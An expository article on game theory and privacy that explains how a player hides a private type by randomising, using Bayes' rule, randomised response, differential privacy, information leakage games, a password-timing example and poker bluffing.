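# Hiding a private type by randomising actions: what an observer can infer and when the secret survives

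## Types, mixtures and Bayes' rule

In game theory, a player has private information when it knows something about the situation that the other players do not. If it has to act in public, its actions become evidence about what it knows. One way to protect the secret is to choose actions at random, with probabilities that make the same action plausible under different secrets. In the basic model, a hider knows the secret and acts, and an observer sees the actions and revises its beliefs. The literature calls them the "informed" and "uninformed" players, or the "sender" and "receiver". Renault's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* gives several examples: firms that do not know their rivals' production costs, traders bargaining over an asset of uncertain final value, and a war in which one side may be able to read the other's messages.

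Suppose that a smuggler has a buyer in one of two ports, north or south. The odds are even, and the smuggler knows which port it is, while the coast patrol does not. Every night the smuggler sends a boat to one port, and the patrol, at the same moment, picks one port to guard. The smuggler earns 1 if the boat goes to the buyer's port and the patrol is at the other one, and 0 in every other case. The patrol loses whatever the smuggler earns. In the morning the patrol learns where the boat went, but not whether anybody bought the cargo. (The ports are only an illustration; the payoffs are those of a standard example in Renault's survey.)

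The smuggler can always send the boat to the buyer. On the first night this earns 1/2 on average, because the patrol can only guess, and no plan does better if there is only one night. But from the second night on, the patrol knows which port to guard and can hold the smuggler to 0. Alternatively, the smuggler can choose the port by tossing a fair coin every night, wherever the buyer is. The patrol then learns nothing, but half the boats go to a port with no buyer, so the smuggler earns 1/4 a night on average. Over two nights, both plans earn an average total of 1/2. Over ten nights, tossing the coin earns 2.5, while sending every boat to the buyer still earns 1/2.

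In this game the smuggler can guarantee at most 1/4 a night in the long run, which is the same as a smuggler who did not know where the buyer was would earn. The secret gives no long-run advantage because the smuggler can benefit from it only by acting on it, which reveals it.

### Types and the prior

The buyer's port is the smuggler's *type*. A type is the hider's private information, drawn at random at the start from a set of possibilities that both players know. The observer's *prior* is the probability it assigns to each type before it sees any action, here one half for each port.

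The economist John Harsanyi introduced types to solve a problem that had held up the theory of games in which players do not know each other's payoffs. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I*, described two such players. What player 1 does depends on its beliefs about player 2's payoffs, on its beliefs about player 2's beliefs about player 1's payoffs, and so on without end. Harsanyi replaced this series with a lottery. Before play begins, chance draws the types from a probability distribution that all players know, and each player learns only its own type. Every player then knows the rules but has not seen the whole draw, much as card players know the deck but not each other's hands, so the standard methods of game theory apply.

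The lottery is a modelling device, and no actual draw need have taken place. It does require that a single distribution could have produced the beliefs of all players. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III*, Harsanyi proved that where such a distribution exists, it is essentially unique. With one hider and one observer, the requirement is easy to meet. The hider knows its own type, so the only belief about types that matters is the observer's prior, which the hider must also know.

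### Using a secret or concealing it

The question of how to use a secret over many encounters came out of work on arms control in the same years. In *An interview with Robert Aumann* (Hart, 2006), Aumann recalled that a Princeton consulting firm began working in 1964 for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on the Geneva negotiations with the Soviet Union. The mathematicians Aumann and Michael Maschler, whom Richard Stearns later joined, noticed that the negotiations were repeated and that neither side knew how many weapons the other held. An American proposal in one round might change what the Soviet side believed about the American arsenal, and so change what it did in later rounds.

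Their reports to the agency, from 1966 to 1968, founded the study of repeated games with incomplete information. For a long time few people could get copies. Sorin, who reviewed the 1995 book that collected the reports, first saw them cited in another paper in 1978 and had to get copies through a colleague. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the three asked whether an informed player should use its information for short-run gains, at the risk of revealing it, or conceal it to gain more later. Aumann's summary to Hart was that "in the long run, you cannot use information without revealing it".

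The smuggler and the patrol play a *zero-sum* game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Hart added in the interview that when interests partly coincide, a player may want the other side to learn its secret. The other side may then doubt the player's message, since a player of another type might gain by sending the same one.

### Strategies

A strategy is a rule that specifies what a player does in every case. A *pure* strategy prescribes a definite action in each case, while a *mixed* strategy chooses at random with set probabilities. The hider knows its type when it acts, so its strategy has a part for each type. The probabilities with which a type chooses each action are that type's *mixture*, and the *support* of a mixture is the set of actions that have positive probability. If a smuggler with a buyer in the north sends the boat north three nights in four and south one night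 in four, both ports are in the support, but if the boat always goes north, only the north port is.

A hider who acts many times can pick a complete plan at random at the start, or make a new random choice each time. Renault cites a theorem by Harold Kuhn that for any strategy of one kind, some strategy of the other kind produces the same probabilities, whatever the other players do.

How much an action reveals depends on how the types' mixtures differ. Types are *separating* when the action identifies the type, as when each smuggler sails straight to the buyer. They are *pooling* when the action carries no information about the type. Battigalli (2025), in *Signaling Games and Equilibrium*, reserves "pooling" for types that all choose the same single action. But the patrol learns just as little if both types toss the same fair coin, and a strategy in which every type uses the same mixture,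 whether random or not, is called a *non-revealing strategy*. *Partially revealing* behaviour falls between these extremes and shifts the observer's belief without making the type certain. Economists who write about signaling usually call it "semi-separating", as in the lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024).

Randomness alone therefore does not hide the type. Suppose each port has two landing places, and the smuggler picks at random between the two northern ones if the buyer is in the north and between the two southern ones if the buyer is in the south. The patrol cannot predict the landing place, but it knows the type after one night. To stay hidden, a type has to take actions that the other type might also have taken.

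### Bayes' rule

The observer turns an action into a belief by means of Bayes' rule. In Battigalli's notation, with the subscripts left out, the rule for a type given an action is

μ(θ | a) = β(a | θ) · p(θ) / Σ β(a | θ′) · p(θ′)

Here θ is the type and a is the action the observer saw. The prior probability of the type is p(θ), and β(a | θ) is the probability that type θ's mixture gives to action a. The sum in the denominator runs over all possible types θ′ and equals the total probability of action a. The result, μ(θ | a), is the *posterior*, the probability of type θ once the observer has seen a.

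Battigalli compares each type to an urn with its own mix of balls. Chance picks an urn, the hider draws a ball from it, and the observer, who knows what every urn contains, tries to infer which urn the ball came from. The observer learns nothing from a ball that is equally common in all the urns, but can identify the urn from a ball that only one urn contains.

With two types, north (N) and south (S), dividing one posterior by the other removes the denominator:

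μ(N | a) / μ(S | a) = [β(a | N) / β(a | S)] · [p(N) / p(S)]

The first factor on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the action under one type divided by its probability under the other. The odds after the action are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. If the north type sails north three nights in four and the south type one night in four, a northbound boat has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the north type. Only the ratio matters, so an action that is equally rare under both types leaves the belief unchanged.

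### What the observer knows

To apply the rule, the observer needs the numbers β(a | θ). Renault notes that the uninformed player can compute its new beliefs only if it knows the informed player's strategy. The standard assumption in this literature is that the observer knows the prior and every type's mixture. It does not know the hider's type, or the result of the hider's random draw until the action is public.

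We assume that the observer knows the hider's mixtures, even though the hider would not announce them. One reason is that in an equilibrium each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, and an observer who is wrong about the hider's mixtures will generally not choose a best reply to them. A more practical reason is that the observer knows the prior and the hider's possible payoffs, so it can work through the hider's problem itself. If the hider's reasoning singles out one set of mixtures, the observer can arrive at the same set, so a plan that works only if the observer doesn't think of it is a poor one.

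In zero-sum games a theorem backs the assumption up. Write g(x, y) for the hider's expected earnings when its types use the mixtures x and the observer follows the strategy y. If the game has finitely many actions and rounds, the minmax theorem gives

max over x of min over y of g(x, y) = min over y of max over x of g(x, y)

On the left, the observer picks its reply knowing x. On the right, the observer commits first and the hider replies. Since the two sides are equal, a hider with optimal mixtures loses nothing if the observer learns them. Sorin notes that the proof for games with finitely many rounds uses this step to assume that the observer knows the hider's strategy. The smuggler could tell the patrol about the nightly coin toss and still earn 1/4. But if the patrol learned the result of the toss before setting out, it would go to the same port as the boat, and the smuggler would earn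 0. The smuggler would also earn 0 if the patrol learned the buyer's port.

The assumption that the observer knows the hider's mixtures is harder to defend outside zero-sum games. No general theorem shows that having its mixtures known is harmless to the hider in these games, and a game may have several equilibria, so the observer may not be able to work out which mixtures to expect by solving the hider's problem. Real observers have to estimate the mixtures from past behaviour or guess them, and a hider can sometimes exploit their mistakes. Harsanyi's second paper devotes a section to a numerical example of exploiting an opponent's erroneous beliefs. Still, an observer who knows the mixtures is the right one to plan against when judging how safe a secret is, because a hider seldom has good reason to be confident that the observer is mistaken.

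Theorists have also disagreed about what a mixture is. In the classical view of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a player randomises to keep its choice from the opponent. In the view that goes back to Harsanyi, the probabilities describe the opponent's uncertainty about a player whose choice may depend on small private facts. Reny and Robson, in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, combine the two views in a model where a player's type is the probability it assigns to its opponent finding out its mixed strategy. Bayes' rule works the same way on either view, since the observer needs only the probabilities.

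### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs that meets three conditions. Each type of hider puts positive probability only on actions that maximise its payoff, given how the observer will respond. The observer responds optimally to each action given its posterior. The posterior follows from the prior and the hider's mixtures by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

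If no type ever takes some action, the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero and the formula gives no answer. Such an action is an *off-path action*, and the definition lets the observer believe anything after it. This freedom can support odd results. In one of Battigalli's examples there are two equally likely types, and the first player can either stop the game or continue. The first type gains by continuing if the second player responds favourably and loses otherwise. The second type does worse by continuing whatever the response. In one equilibrium the first type continues, the second type stops, and the second player responds favourably. But there are also equilibria in which both types stop because the second player would respond unfavourably, believing that anyone who continued was the second type with a probability of at least one half. Since nobody continues, no evidence ever contradicts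 that belief.

Battigalli objects that the belief cannot explain the action. The second type could only lose by continuing, so a second player who assumes that people act on purpose should conclude that it faces the first type and respond favourably. Game theorists have proposed several other such conditions to rule out implausible beliefs. The problem does not arise if every type of hider takes every action with positive probability, because the observer can then apply Bayes' rule to any action it sees.

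## When one observed action leaves the type in doubt

By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of each type is its term, β(a | θ) · p(θ), divided by the sum of all the terms. Whether one action reveals the type therefore depends on which terms are zero. Below, a *possible* type is one with a positive prior.

### Three conditions on the mixtures

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a type given an action is one term divided by a sum that includes it, so it equals 1 only if the other terms are zero. An action therefore proves the type when only one possible type ever takes it. This means no action proves the type exactly when every action that can occur has positive probability under at least two possible types.

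The same fraction is 0 only if its numerator is 0, which for a possible type means that the type never takes the action. So if all possible types have the same support, the observer never rules any of them out, and otherwise some action rules out at least one of them.

The posterior equals the prior only if β(a | θ) equals the denominator in Bayes' rule, which is the same for every type. An action therefore leaves the observer's belief unchanged exactly when all possible types take it with the same probability. If this holds for every action, the hider's strategy is non-revealing.

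With only two types, ruling one out proves the other, so a strategy that never proves a type also never rules one out. This need not hold with three types. Suppose the smuggler's buyer may also be in a middle port. The north type tosses a coin between the north and middle ports, the middle type between middle and south, and the south type between south and north. Two types use each port, so the patrol cannot tell where the buyer is from a single boat. But it can always rule out one type. For example, a boat in the middle port cannot come from the south type. If the smuggler uses its other port the next night, the patrol knows the type.

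An action can also be uninformative when other actions in the same strategy reveal the type. If both types stay at home on three nights in ten and otherwise sail straight to the buyer, the patrol learns nothing about the type on a night without a boat, but it can identify the type once a boat sails.

All three conditions concern actions that some type takes. Off-path actions are a separate problem.

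### Overlap that falls short of equality

Most mixtures lie between full separation and equality. In the earlier two-port example with an even prior, let X be a boat sent north and Y a boat sent south. The north type plays X with probability 0.8, and the south type does so with probability 0.4.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the north type | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability under the south type | 0.4 | 0.6 |
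| Overall probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Posterior on the north type | 2/3 | 1/4 |

The posterior probability of the north type is 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3 after X and 0.1 / 0.4 = 1/4 after Y. Y moves the patrol's belief further because its likelihood ratio is 3 in favour of the south type, while that of X is 2 in favour of the north type. Weighted by how often each action occurs, the posteriors average 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 1/2, which is the prior. The average equals the prior for any mixtures, so a hider cannot, on average, mislead an observer who knows the mixtures and can only limit how much the observer learns.

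The two types' mixtures in this example have the same support, so no single boat can prove or rule out either type. The same would be true if the north type played X with probability 0.99 and the south type with probability 0.01, but a northbound boat would then make the odds 99 to 1 that the buyer is in the north, and a southbound boat would make them 99 to 1 that the buyer is in the south. Equal supports only prevent certainty, and a patrol can decide which port to guard without it. To judge how well the mixtures protect the secret, we need to measure what the observer can do with the posterior.

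### The chance of guessing right

One measure is the probability that the observer names the right type after seeing one action. Its best guess is the type with the largest prior times likelihood, so

chance of guessing right = Σ over a of max over θ of p(θ) · β(a | θ)

In the example, the larger product is 0.4 for X and 0.3 for Y, so the patrol is right with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Without seeing a boat, it would be right half the time. With mixtures of 0.99 and 0.01, that probability is 0.99.

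For two types and an even prior, this number has a simple link to the *total variation distance* between the mixtures, which is half the sum, over all actions, of the absolute differences between the two probabilities. The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half their difference. Applying this to each action gives

chance of guessing right = 1/2 + (total variation distance) / 2

The distance in the example is 0.4, which again gives the observer a 0.7 chance of guessing the type correctly. At distance 0 the observer can only guess at random, and at distance 1 the types share no action, so the observer is always right.

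For more types and other priors, Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues (2020), in *Bayes Security*, divide the observer's chance of error after seeing the action by its chance of error before. In the example the ratio is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. They prove that the ratio is smallest, which is worst for the hider, when the prior puts one half on each of the two types whose mixtures are furthest apart. The ratio then equals 1 minus the total variation distance between those two mixtures. So a hider with a hundred types can judge its mixtures by the most distinguishable pair, without knowing what the observer believed beforehand. With the mixtures in the example, an observer who has seen the boat is at least 0.6 times as likely to err as before, whatever its prior.

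The number of actions also limits how much one observation can help the observer. Suppose we find the highest probability that any type gives to each action and add these up. One observation can multiply the observer's chance of guessing the type by at most this sum, which is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 in the example. No term can exceed 1, so the sum can't exceed the number of actions. If a smuggler has a hundred equally likely buyers but can only send the boat north or south, seeing one boat raises the patrol's chance of naming the buyer from 1 in 100 to at most 2 in 100.

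A success rate can mislead when the prior is lopsided. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues describe an attacker who wants to know whether a record belongs to a data set when only one record in ten does. By always guessing that it doesn't, the attacker is right 90% of the time without learning anything. The success rate can also stay the same when the observer does learn something. If the patrol starts out 90% sure that the buyer is in the north, and the mixtures are still 0.8 and 0.4, it will guess north after seeing either boat and be right 90% of the time, as it would be without seeing the boat. But its belief that the buyer is in the north moves to 95% or 75%, depending on the boat, and that may matter for decisions other than a plain guess.

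We can instead measure the observer's remaining uncertainty by Shannon entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. *Connecting Randomized Response, Post-Randomization, Differential Privacy and t-Closeness via Deniability and Permutation* (2018) proposes entropy as a measure of how well a person can deny an answer. Under the lopsided prior, the patrol's average uncertainty falls from about 0.47 bits to 0.42, so entropy reflects the leak while the success rate does not.

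Both measures are averages over actions, so they can hide a rare action that reveals the type. Suppose both types send the boat north half the time. The south type sends it south the other half. The north type sends it south 49% of the time and, in the remaining 1%, to a cove that the south type never uses. With an even prior, the patrol guesses the type correctly with probability 0.505, hardly better than chance. But if the boat lands at the cove, the patrol knows for certain that the type is north.

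### Capping the likelihood ratio

A hider who wants protection after every action, including the rare ones, can put a limit on the likelihood ratio itself. The requirement is that, for some number K, every action a and every pair of types θ and θ′,

β(a | θ) ≤ K · β(a | θ′)

The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so no action can then multiply or divide the odds between two types by more than K. The largest ratio in the example is 3, so with an even prior, the patrol's belief in either type stays between 1/4 and 3/4 after it sees one boat. A southbound boat moves the belief to these limits.

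Any finite cap K forces all types to have the same support, because if one type never takes an action, no other type can take it either. An observer can therefore never rule out a type. Lowering K to 1 makes the mixtures identical, so the observer's belief never changes.

In data privacy the same requirement is called *local differential privacy*, and K is usually written e^ε, so a small ε means strong protection. Chen, Sheffet and Vadhan (2014), in *Privacy Games*, state the corresponding guarantee for beliefs, that no observer's probability changes by more than a factor of e^ε. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues show that, for every prior, the cap keeps the observer's error rate at or above 2 / (1 + K) times what it was before the action was observed. If the prior is even and K is 3, the observer is right at most three times in four. The mixtures in the example protect the type slightly better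 than this bound, with the observer right seven times in ten, because only one of their two ratios reaches 3.

An observer's guesses can stay near chance even when no finite cap holds, as with the smuggler who has the secret cove. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues count the cap's strictness among the drawbacks of differential privacy, since the noise needed to meet it after every possible action can reduce utility substantially. An observer also cannot verify a cap from the record alone, because an action that breaks it may be too rare to appear there.

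The cap also doesn't limit what the observer already believed. If the odds on one type were 50 to 1 before the action, a ratio of 3 in favour of that type raises them to 150 to 1.

### Randomised response

Warner proposed the best-known method of this kind in 1965, for surveys. According to *Optimal Differentially Private Mechanisms for Randomised Response* (2016), he wanted to remove the bias that arises when people refuse to answer sensitive questions or answer them falsely. In a common version, the respondent tosses a coin where the interviewer can't see it and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the respondent tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

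The respondent is the hider, the true answer is the type and the spoken answer is the action. A respondent says "yes" with probability 3/4 if the true answer is yes and 1/4 if it is no. The likelihood ratio is 3 for either spoken answer, so K is 3. *A Statistical Overview on Data Privacy* (2020) gives this as ε = ln 3. A respondent who said "yes" can always claim that the answer came from the coin.

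The interviewer can still learn about the group. If a share t of the population has the trait, the share of "yes" answers will be about 1/4 + t/2, so if 30% say "yes", about 10% have the trait. A "yes" then raises the probability that a particular respondent has the trait from 10% to 25%, and a "no" lowers it to about 4%. With a thousand respondents, the coin raises the standard error of the estimate to about 3 percentage points, from about 1 if everybody answered a direct question honestly, so the survey needs about nine times as many people for the same precision.

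The strength of the protection depends on r, the probability that the first coin requires a truthful answer. *Nonparametric extensions of randomized response for private confidence sets* (2022) gives the formula K = 1 + 2r / (1 − r), so K is about 1.2 when r is 0.1 and 19 when r is 0.9. The protection remains even when the interviewer knows who gave which answer. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) reports that Google's Chrome browser has used a system based on this method to detect security problems.

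A small change in the rule removes the cap. *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* (2025) describes a variant by Mangat in which the respondent tells the truth with some probability and otherwise always says "yes". People who have the trait never say "no" under this rule, so a "no" proves that the respondent doesn't have it. A "yes" proves nothing, and if the respondent tells the truth half the time, its likelihood ratio is only 2, lower than under Warner's method. Whether this matters depends on which type needs protecting. People who have the trait are safer than before, and people who don't have it can be cleared with certainty, which few of them would mind. But if either answer could do harm, as when two hostile groups both want to know whose side a person is on, Mangat's rule completely exposes anyone who says "no".

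A survey designer can ask respondents to toss coins, but a hider with its own interests will randomise only if it benefits from doing so. Chen and colleagues tested this with a game in which a company offers a customer a coupon. In their illustration, a customer asks a car insurer for one of two coupons, one for an eyewear shop and the other for a car race. The insurer hopes to learn who has bad eyesight and who likes to drive fast, and then tries to profit from what the request reveals, at the customer's expense.

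The customer's behaviour depends on how the insurer profits. When the insurer states a probability for the customer's type and a symmetric scoring rule rewards it for accuracy, both types randomise. The insurer's posterior is then equally far from one half after either request, much as in randomised response with even odds. When the insurer guesses the type and collects a fixed sum for being right, at least one type always asks for the same coupon. If the customer's valuation of the coupon is also private and varies continuously, customers who value their preferred coupon highly ask for it and the rest ask for the other. No customer randomises, but the insurer is as uncertain as if they did. When the insurer may also decline to guess, both types randomise for some values of the coupon and not for others. Randomised response is therefore a good benchmark for what mixtures can achieve, but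 a hider with its own interests may not choose it.

### Drawing a rule in secret

A hider can produce a mixture by drawing at random from a few fixed rules, each of which specifies what every type does. The smuggler might have two rules, one to sail to the buyer's port and one to sail to the other port. A patrol that knows which rule is in force can infer the buyer's port from where a single boat goes. But if the smuggler picks the rule by secretly tossing a fair coin, the boat is equally likely to go to either port wherever the buyer is, so the patrol learns nothing about the buyer's port.

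*Information Leakage Games* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2017) builds a theory on this effect. A defender chooses which of several programs will process a secret, and an attacker, who sees the output and may control part of the input, tries to infer the secret. The attacker's payoff is the amount of information that leaks, measured for example by the chance of guessing the secret correctly. One example is the smuggler's coin in another form. Both programs add the secret bit to a bit that the attacker supplies, and one of them also flips the result. An attacker who knows which program ran guesses the secret with probability 1. If the defender picks one program with probability q and hides the choice, the attacker's chance is the larger of q and 1 − q, which is 1/2 for a fair draw.

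If the payoff were money, mixing two options that each pay 1 would also pay 1. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues illustrate the difference in *Information Leakage Games* (2020), a longer paper with the same main title, using a prize in one of two treasure chests, one with 100 gold coins and the other with 200. A winner whose chest is chosen by a coin toss gets 150 coins on average, whether or not they ever learn which chest it was. Now suppose a go-between puts a yes-or-no question to one of two oracles, one that always tells the truth and one that always lies. Either oracle's answer would settle the question for somebody who knew which oracle had given it, but the answer is worthless if the go-between picks the oracle by a hidden toss.

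The reason lies in the formula for guessing. Let f and g be the mixtures that two rules prescribe, and let the hider use f with probability q. For every action a,

max over θ of p(θ) · [q f(a | θ) + (1 − q) g(a | θ)] ≤ q · max over θ of p(θ) f(a | θ) + (1 − q) · max over θ of p(θ) g(a | θ)

On the left, the observer must make one guess for both rules. On the right, it knows the rule and can choose the best guess for each. Summing over actions shows that a hidden draw leaks at most the average of what the rules leak separately, so leakage is a *convex* function of the hider's weights. If the observer sees the draw, leakage equals that average. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition*, prove both statements for a broad class of measures that includes the chance of guessing right and those based on Shannon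 entropy.

Hiding the draw lowers the observer's chance of guessing correctly only if the observer would have guessed differently under different rules. The 2017 paper includes a case in which hiding it does not help. A defender wants to know whether he is richer than the attacker without revealing his own wealth, and can have a server compute either "at most as rich" or "at least as rich". The attacker's best guess after each output is the same under both programs, so the leakage with a hidden draw is exactly the average of the two programs' leakage.

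### Two separate benefits of randomising

Randomising makes a defender's action harder to predict, as in any game where players try to outguess each other. It also makes the action harder to interpret afterwards. An example from Alvim and colleagues (2018) separates the two effects. The secret is a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The attacker supplies an input bit, the defender chooses a program, and the attacker sees the output.

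On input 0, program 0 always outputs 0, which reveals nothing, and program 1 outputs the opposite of the secret, which reveals everything. On input 1, program 0 outputs the secret itself, while program 1 outputs the secret one time in three and its opposite two times in three. An attacker who knows which program ran therefore guesses right with these probabilities:

| | Input 0 | Input 1 |
|---|---|---|
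| Program 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Program 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

If the attacker learns which program the defender chose before supplying the input, it picks the input that reveals everything and is always right. If it learns the choice only when the output appears, the defender does best to run program 0 with probability 2/5, and the attacker is right with probability 4/5 (0.80) because it could not predict the choice. If it never learns the choice, the defender does best to run program 0 with probability 4/7, and the attacker is right with probability 5/7 (about 0.71). This further drop comes from the attacker's doubt about how to read the output.

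The effect is larger if the defender can see the attacker's input before choosing. Against input 1, it can run program 0 with probability 1/4 and program 1 with probability 3/4. The output is then 0 with probability 1/2 whatever the secret is, so the attacker learns nothing. Both programs leak on this input, but in opposite directions, and with these weights the leaks cancel. If the attacker could see which program ran, it would still guess the secret correctly at least two times in three.

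Alvim and colleagues present these games as a departure from standard game theory, because the payoff of a mixture is no longer the average payoff of its parts. This violates the *independence* axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory, which says that a preference between two options should survive mixing each with the same third option. The departure is smaller than it may seem, because the game becomes an ordinary zero-sum game with average payoffs and the same value if we count the attacker's guess as a move and pay it 1 for guessing right. The payoff becomes convex when we leave the guess out and assume that the attacker guesses well. The minmax theorem still holds, so the defender can publish its probabilities without loss as long as it hides which action it draws.

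The defender in these games uses the same probabilities whatever the secret is. The 2017 paper notes that a defender might sometimes do better by varying the probabilities with the secret, but leaves this for later work.

### Keeping the draw private

An observer learns nothing about the type from the outcome of the draw alone, but can sometimes infer it from the outcome and the action together, as the patrol can when it has seen the smuggler's boat and learns the result of the toss. Someone who hides a type therefore also has to hide the draw, both during the action and afterwards.

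In randomised response, an interviewer who sees the first coin knows that every answer after heads is true. Seeing the coin need not change the chance of guessing right. With even odds, the interviewer is right three times in four when the coin is hidden. When it is visible, the interviewer is always right after heads and right half the time after tails, which also averages 3/4. But there is no longer a limit on how sure the interviewer can be about a respondent, because half of the respondents have now revealed their answer for certain. Under differential privacy, as Alvim and colleagues observe in the 2020 paper, a visible random choice is in general only as safe as its least safe option.

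The draw can also leak even if nobody announces it. Two programs may take different times to run, which lets the attacker tell which one produced the output. Alvim and colleagues also restrict their hidden draws to programs with the same possible outputs, since an output that only one program can produce might reveal which one ran. This is the problem of unequal supports, applied to rules instead of types.

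Their case study is a password checker that compares an attempt with the password bit by bit and stops at the first mismatch. An attacker can tell from the time it takes how many bits matched before that. In their three-bit example, some passwords are more likely than others, and the most likely, 011, has probability 0.44. An attacker who tries 011, times the reply and then guesses will be right with probability 0.93. This probability is the same for all six orders of checking the bits, so changing the order doesn't help.

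One remedy is to compare all the bits every time, which reduces the attacker's chance to 0.66. This is slow for long passwords because it takes one comparison per bit, while the checker that stops early takes about two on average if the password or the attempt is random. The defender can instead draw one of the six orders at random for each attempt. If the attacker can see the order, its chance is still 0.93. If the order stays hidden, the chance falls to 0.66, the same as with the full check, and no other first attempt does better against the random order. A rejection still takes one, two or three steps, but the two most likely remaining passwords, 010 and 111, are equally likely to produce each of these times.

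## How often to imitate another type

So far we have asked what the observer can infer from fixed mixtures. But an observer usually acts on its belief, and its response determines how much each action is worth to the hider. If one type never imitates another, its actions reveal its type, but if it does so too often, the observer stops believing the imitation. A simple poker game shows how the stakes determine the right frequency.

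### A bet that may be a bluff

*The Endgame in Poker*, by Ferguson and Ferguson, describes a hand of five-card stud, in which each player has four cards face up and one face down. The hider shows a 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the observer shows a pair of kings. Only the hider has seen its own face-down card. If that card is a 4 or a 9, the hider's type is strong and it wins the hand. With any other card, its type is weak and it loses.

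The pot already holds P. The hider can check (bet nothing), and the better hand then takes the pot, or it can bet B. If it bets, the observer can fold, which gives the hider the pot, or call by matching the bet, and the better hand then takes the pot and both bets. Suppose for now that strong and weak hands are equally likely.

A player with a strong hand should always bet, since checking wins P and betting wins at least P. The player must then decide how often to bet with a weak hand.

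Let q be the observer's posterior probability, after a bet, that the hider is bluffing. Calling wins P + B if the hand is weak and loses B if it is strong, while folding earns nothing more. The observer is therefore indifferent when q(P + B) = (1 − q)B, which gives

q = B / (P + 2B)

A weak hand that checks earns nothing. If it bets, it wins P when the observer folds and loses B when the observer calls. Let c be the probability of a call. The bluffer is indifferent when (1 − c)P = cB, or

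c = P / (P + B)

In equilibrium both equations must hold. If q were higher than B / (P + 2B), the observer would call every bet, so no weak hand would bet and q would be 0. If q were lower, the observer would always fold, so every weak hand would bet and q would be 1/2, which is too high. So q must equal B / (P + 2B). Weak hands must then bet only some of the time, which they will do only if betting and checking earn them the same.

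If a weak hand bets with probability b, Bayes' rule gives q = b / (1 + b), and so b = B / (P + B). When the bet equals the pot, q is 1/3, c is 1/2 and b is 1/2, so a weak hand bets half the time. With pot and bet both equal to 1, the hider's average earnings are:

| A weak hand bets | Observer always folds | Observer always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Half the time | 0.75 | 0.75 |
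| Always | 1.00 | 0.50 |

If the observer knows the mixture and replies as well as it can, a hider that never bluffs or always bluffs earns 0.5, and one that bluffs with half its weak hands earns 0.75. The gain over never bluffing comes entirely from strong hands, which earn 1.5 on average because the observer calls half the time. If the hider never bluffed, the observer would never call. Weak hands earn nothing on average whether they bet or check.

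If the probability of a strong hand is w, which need not be one half, the weak hand should bet with probability

b = [w / (1 − w)] · [B / (P + B)]

*Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* (1971) gives the same rule. In its example, a player who appears to have a one in four chance of holding the better hand should bluff with a pot-sized bet one time in six. The bluffing frequency reaches 1 when w = (P + B) / (P + 2B), which is 2/3 for a pot-sized bet. If strong hands are at least that common, a weak hand can bet every time and the observer does best to fold. Below that threshold, the weak type can imitate the strong type less often as strong hands become rarer.

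The size of the bet matters as well. With even odds on the two types, the equilibrium is:

| Bet | Posterior on a bluff | Weak hand bets | Observer calls | Hider's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 of the pot |
| The pot | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 of the pot |
| Twice the pot | 2/5 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5/6 of the pot |

As the bet grows, the weak hand bets more often and the observer's posterior after a bet approaches the prior. Ferguson and Ferguson report a result by Cutler that the hider may as well always bet the maximum. They also warn against letting the bet size depend on the hand. If strong hands bet larger amounts than weak ones, the observer can infer the type from the amount, even if the hider bluffs at the right frequency.

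### Doubt after a bet, certainty after a check

Strong hands always bet, while weak hands sometimes bet and sometimes check. If the bet is pot-sized and strong and weak hands are equally likely, weak hands bet half the time, so the hider bets three times in four. After a bet, the observer puts the chance of a strong hand at 2/3. A check, which happens one time in four, proves that the hand is weak. The posteriors average to the prior, as they must: 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/2.

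In Mangat's variant of randomised response, too, one type sometimes gives the other's answer and never the reverse. Being exposed by a check doesn't hurt the hider in this game, because the game is then over and a weak hand would have lost the pot anyway. It would hurt if the observer could still use the information, for example in a later round of betting.

The derivation also relies on both players agreeing about w. Ferguson and Ferguson remark that in a real game this would be "truly remarkable", since w depends on everything that happened in earlier rounds. The observer's own hidden card changes its estimate in a way the hider can't see. A player may also give its hand away through hesitation or nervousness, and can't allow for this if it doesn't notice.

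### Each player's odds depend on the other's payoffs

Ferguson and Ferguson call the method the *indifference principle*. If an opponent mixes two actions, a player should play so that the opponent is indifferent between them. The hider's bluffing rate therefore comes from the observer's payoffs, and the observer's calling rate comes from the hider's.

Even if the hider enjoys bluffing, so that each successful bluff is worth an extra P to it, it doesn't bluff more often in equilibrium. The observer's payoffs haven't changed, so the weak hand still bets half the time when the bet equals the pot. Instead, the observer calls more often. A bluff now wins 2P or loses P, so the observer has to call two times in three, instead of one in two, to keep the bluffer indifferent.

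A second puzzle is why anyone would randomise at these exact odds. A hider with a weak hand earns the same from betting as from checking, so their own payoff gives them no reason to bet half the time rather than always or never. The exact frequency matters only because the observer would exploit any other, and a hider who plays once may not care about that.

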